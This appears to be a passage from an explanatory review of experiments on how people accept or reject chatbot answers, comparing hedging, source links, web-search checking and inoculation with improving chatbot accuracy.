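With invented values of 90% for *a*, 30% for *b*, 60% for *w* and 10% for *r*, discernment is (0.9 − 0.3) × (0.6 − 0.1), or 0.30. If the chatbot hedges right and wrong answers equally often, discernment is zero, however strongly people react to the hedging. A disclaimer on every answer is the extreme case, with *w* and *r* both at 100%.

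Companies may not want their chatbots to hedge. In the medical experiment, hedging with "I'm not sure" lowered people's willingness to depend on the chatbot (trust intention) from 3.25 to 2.91. Their trusting beliefs about it barely changed, at 3.86 out of 5 compared with 3.90 without hedging.

### Source links and visible contradictions

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* has the clearest evidence that a measure can improve both kinds of judgement. In August 2024, 308 Americans answered eight two-choice questions with help from an invented chatbot called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Theta gave an answer alone, with an explanation, with three source links, or with both. Participants could click the links but were asked not to do their own searches.

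| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | *T* − *F* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.11 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.05 |
| Source links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.05 |
| Explanation and source links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.03 |

The negative scores arise because the researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so the false answers sounded more plausible than the true ones. Adding source links to an answer raised acceptance of right answers by 6 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10. Adding explanations raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers.

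Links alone gave the best discernment between true and false answers, but they would not always lead people to the most correct answers. Adding an explanation to the links raises people's accuracy by 6.5 points when the chatbot is right and lowers it by 8.7 points when the chatbot is wrong. The explanation therefore improves overall accuracy if the chatbot is right more than about 57% of the time, as most chatbots would be on most questions. Links alone might still be better for questions where a false answer is dangerous.

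Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked a link, and people were no more likely to click when the answer was wrong. People rejected 37% of wrong answers when they opened a link, 24% when they ignored the links and about 20% when there were none. People who click may be more careful in general, so opening a link may not explain the whole difference.

The links also led to real pages that were mostly accurate, so a wrong answer often appeared directly above links to evidence against it. A chatbot that got its error from a bad web page would presumably link to that page. Some participants said that the presence of links alone made an answer more credible. If so, links to poor sources could make false answers more convincing.

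People may be less likely to accept a false answer that contradicts itself. Three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the populations it gave, about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, put the share at about half. Participants still accepted 69.7% of the self-contradictory answers, compared with 83.3% of the consistent wrong ones. The researchers had not planned the contradictions, so something else about those three questions could explain the difference. None of the right answers contradicted itself, so the study can't show whether a contradiction would reduce acceptance of right answers just as much.

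### Checking by web search

Searching the web to check a false claim can make people more likely to believe it. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) ran five experiments on whether searching helps people judge news stories, reported in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*. In one with 3,006 people, those encouraged to search were 19% more likely to rate a false story as true, according to Scimex's *Fact checking fake news may make you believe it*. This is a relative increase, so if 30 people in 100 would have believed the story without searching, about 36 would believe it after a search.

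The increase was concentrated among people whose search engine returned lower-quality information. Searching also raised belief in true stories from low-quality outlets, but Aslett and colleagues found no consistent increase for true stories from mainstream ones. Searching seems to have made some claims more believable because people found other pages that agreed with them, so its effect was not simply to make people more sceptical or discerning.

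These were news stories, but checking a chatbot's answer can backfire in the same way when the chatbot got its error from the web, as Grok did with its false story about the Bondi Beach attack.

Searching works better when good information is easy to find. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people rated misleading videos before and after searching the internet. Their average rating of the content's credibility fell from 2.2 to 1.9. The participants had not found the videos very credible to begin with. Because the experiment used only misleading videos, it's also unclear whether searching would have lowered belief in accurate ones.

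One small study had people check a chatbot's answers against search results. In *Exploring User Behavior and Validation Proficiency in Assessing Responses*, Huang and Hong (2025) asked 15 young adults to judge ChatGPT's answers to 30 questions about Alzheimer's disease, first from their own knowledge and then with ten Google results beside each answer. ChatGPT was right on 28 questions. With the search results, participants accepted more of the right answers (77%, up from 70%) but also more of the wrong ones (73%, up from 50%). The difference between the two rates, *T* − *F*, fell from 0.20 to 0.04.

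That fall is based on two wrong answers, and the increase in accepting them narrowly missed significance (*p* = .052). Huang and Hong also counted "I'm not sure" as a rejection. Only three people had firmly rejected either wrong answer before seeing the search results, so searching seems mainly to have led unsure people to accept the answers. One of the wrong answers was that tremors are common in Alzheimer's disease. The search results mentioned the symptoms of Parkinson's disease but did not explain the difference, and most participants still failed to reject the claim.

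Participants who clicked more links accepted fewer wrong answers (*r* = −.63). This estimate is rough because there were only 15 participants, and more careful people may simply click more. But the result fits the evidence from Theta's links that reading sources helps more than seeing a list of them.

### Inoculation

People can also prepare before they encounter a falsehood. In the early 1960s, the psychologist William McGuire proposed that people can build resistance to persuasion much as a vaccine builds resistance to disease. People who first see a weakened version of a misleading argument, along with reasons why it is wrong, are then better able to resist the full version. Researchers call this inoculation, or prebunking when it targets misinformation.

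*Conversational Inoculation to Enhance Resistance to Misinformation* (Szabó, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of preparing people to resist misinformation. The study analysed data from 61 participants, who each went through four topics, including binge drinking and dental hygiene. For one topic, a chatbot called Forty presented misconceptions and guided the participant in disproving them. For the others, participants read an essay supporting the truth, wrote their own rebuttals, or had no preparation. They then read a persuasive essay full of falsehoods.

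On a 15-point scale, participants' certainty about the truth fell by 2.18 points with no preparation, 1.80 after reading, 1.62 after writing and 0.50 after talking to Forty. The difference between Forty and no preparation was significant in a direct comparison (*p* = .001), but the overall difference among the four conditions was not (*p* = .09). In a model that allowed for differences between people and topics, none of the three methods had a significant benefit (*p* = .393 for Forty).

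Szabó and colleagues also report that Forty beat reading and writing once they adjusted for how far each person's certainty fell with no preparation. But they made this adjustment by comparing each person's result for every method with the same no-preparation score, which cancels out of any comparison between that person's results for Forty and for reading. The adjustment shouldn't change the comparison, so the stronger result probably comes from something else, such as which outliers the researchers removed.

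A much larger experiment, reported in *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026), gives better evidence that inoculation works. Just before the 2024 US election, 5,432 registered voters received either AI-written material rebutting rumours about voter fraud or inaccurate voter rolls, or material on an unrelated topic. About nine in ten got their material from a chatbot, and the rest got it as an article. Everyone then read two published articles that spread the rumours.

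People who had received the rebuttals believed the rumours less, by 0.32 points on a scale from 0 to 10 at first and by 0.20 points after the election. Their belief in rumours that the material had not covered was also lower, by 0.48 points at first and 0.44 later. The effects are small, but it would be useful if inoculation against one falsehood protected people against others.

It could also mean that people became more dismissive of any claim about election problems, including true ones. Their confidence in the national vote rose slightly at first, so they did not become more cynical about elections. But the experiment did not include an accurate report of a problem, such as a real error in a voter roll, so it cannot show whether people got better at telling true claims from false ones. Linegar and colleagues cite a 2026 meta-analysis which found that inoculation does help people tell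 reliable information from unreliable. Sander van der Linden is an author of both papers.

Neither experiment tested resistance to falsehoods told by a chatbot. In both, people read the falsehood in a text, and a chatbot only provided the help. A chatbot arguing for a falsehood can answer the objections that inoculation has taught people to raise. A chatbot's errors are also hard to rebut in advance. Election officials can guess which rumours will spread, but nobody can predict what a chatbot will invent about one person's medication.

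### What older adults asked for

Researchers devised most of these measures, but in *Leveraging Chatbots to Combat Health Misinformation for Older Adults*, Peng, Lee and Lim asked 17 people with an average age of about 63 to design a chatbot that would help them deal with health misinformation. The workshops took place in December 2021, before ChatGPT was released, and the researchers mostly chose people who were already good at spotting false claims.

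Participants wanted the chatbot to use information from trusted institutions, and preferably to come from such an institution itself. They regarded well-known clinics such as the Mayo Clinic as less political than government agencies. They did not want it to label claims simply true or false, because health information often depends on a person's circumstances. Several wanted it to teach people how to judge claims for themselves. Some thought it should comment only when asked, or in something like a footnote, so that it didn't sound condescending. Participants had little interest in how the algorithm worked and preferred to test the chatbot over time.

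One participant wanted the chatbot to update her when new information appeared on a topic she had already asked about. These updates could correct a false answer, such as Grok's about the Bondi Beach attack, for people who never ask again.

The request for a trusted institution's name on the chatbot is riskier. The name would help if the institution also made the answers more accurate, but a clinic's logo on an unreliable chatbot could lead people to accept its errors, much as the BBC's name made false WhatsApp messages seem more credible. Peng and colleagues did not build or test the chatbot, so the study shows what these people wanted but not whether it would protect them.

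### Warier users or better chatbots?

One response to chatbots' false answers is to make people more suspicious of chatbots in general. Warnings and education can reach users of any chatbot without its maker's cooperation. People also respond to good reasons for suspicion. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, feedback that a chatbot had been wrong several times made people much less likely to adopt its next answer.

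The more accurate a chatbot is, the more true answers people reject when they are suspicious of everything it says. If a warning lowers acceptance of right and wrong answers by the same number of percentage points, and the chatbot is right 95% of the time, people reject 19 more true answers for every additional false one. The warning is worthwhile only if believing a falsehood is at least 19 times as bad as rejecting a truth, which may be the case for drug doses but not for trivia.

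Most experiments use chatbots that are wrong half the time, which makes it harder to see the harm done when people reject right answers. In the medical experiment, "I'm not sure" lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 8.4 points and of right ones by 3.0. If those effects held for a chatbot that was right 95% of the time, hedging every answer would reduce people's overall accuracy by about 2.4 points. Theta's source links would still have increased accuracy, because people accepted more right answers with them.

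Improving the chatbot is an alternative to making people more suspicious. Halving its error rate halves the number of falsehoods people accept, as long as they don't become less careful, and doesn't make them reject more true answers. To get the same result through suspicion, a typical participant in Yazan and colleagues' quiz would have to accept about 17% of wrong answers instead of 35%. If the log-odds of accepting right answers fell by the same amount, the participant would accept 54% of them instead of 75%.

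Chatbots could probably also signal doubt better by using the internal probabilities that Steyvers and colleagues studied. But getting a chatbot to express doubt is difficult, as Fadurudeen found when instructing a model to say that it had no access to live weather alerts.

On this evidence, it makes more sense to improve accuracy, link to good sources and hedge the answers most likely to be wrong than to teach people to distrust chatbots in general. The main exception is when the operator plants a falsehood. The operator then has no reason to let the chatbot express doubt about it or link to a page that refutes it, so users would have to rely on their own caution and on sources the operator doesn't control.
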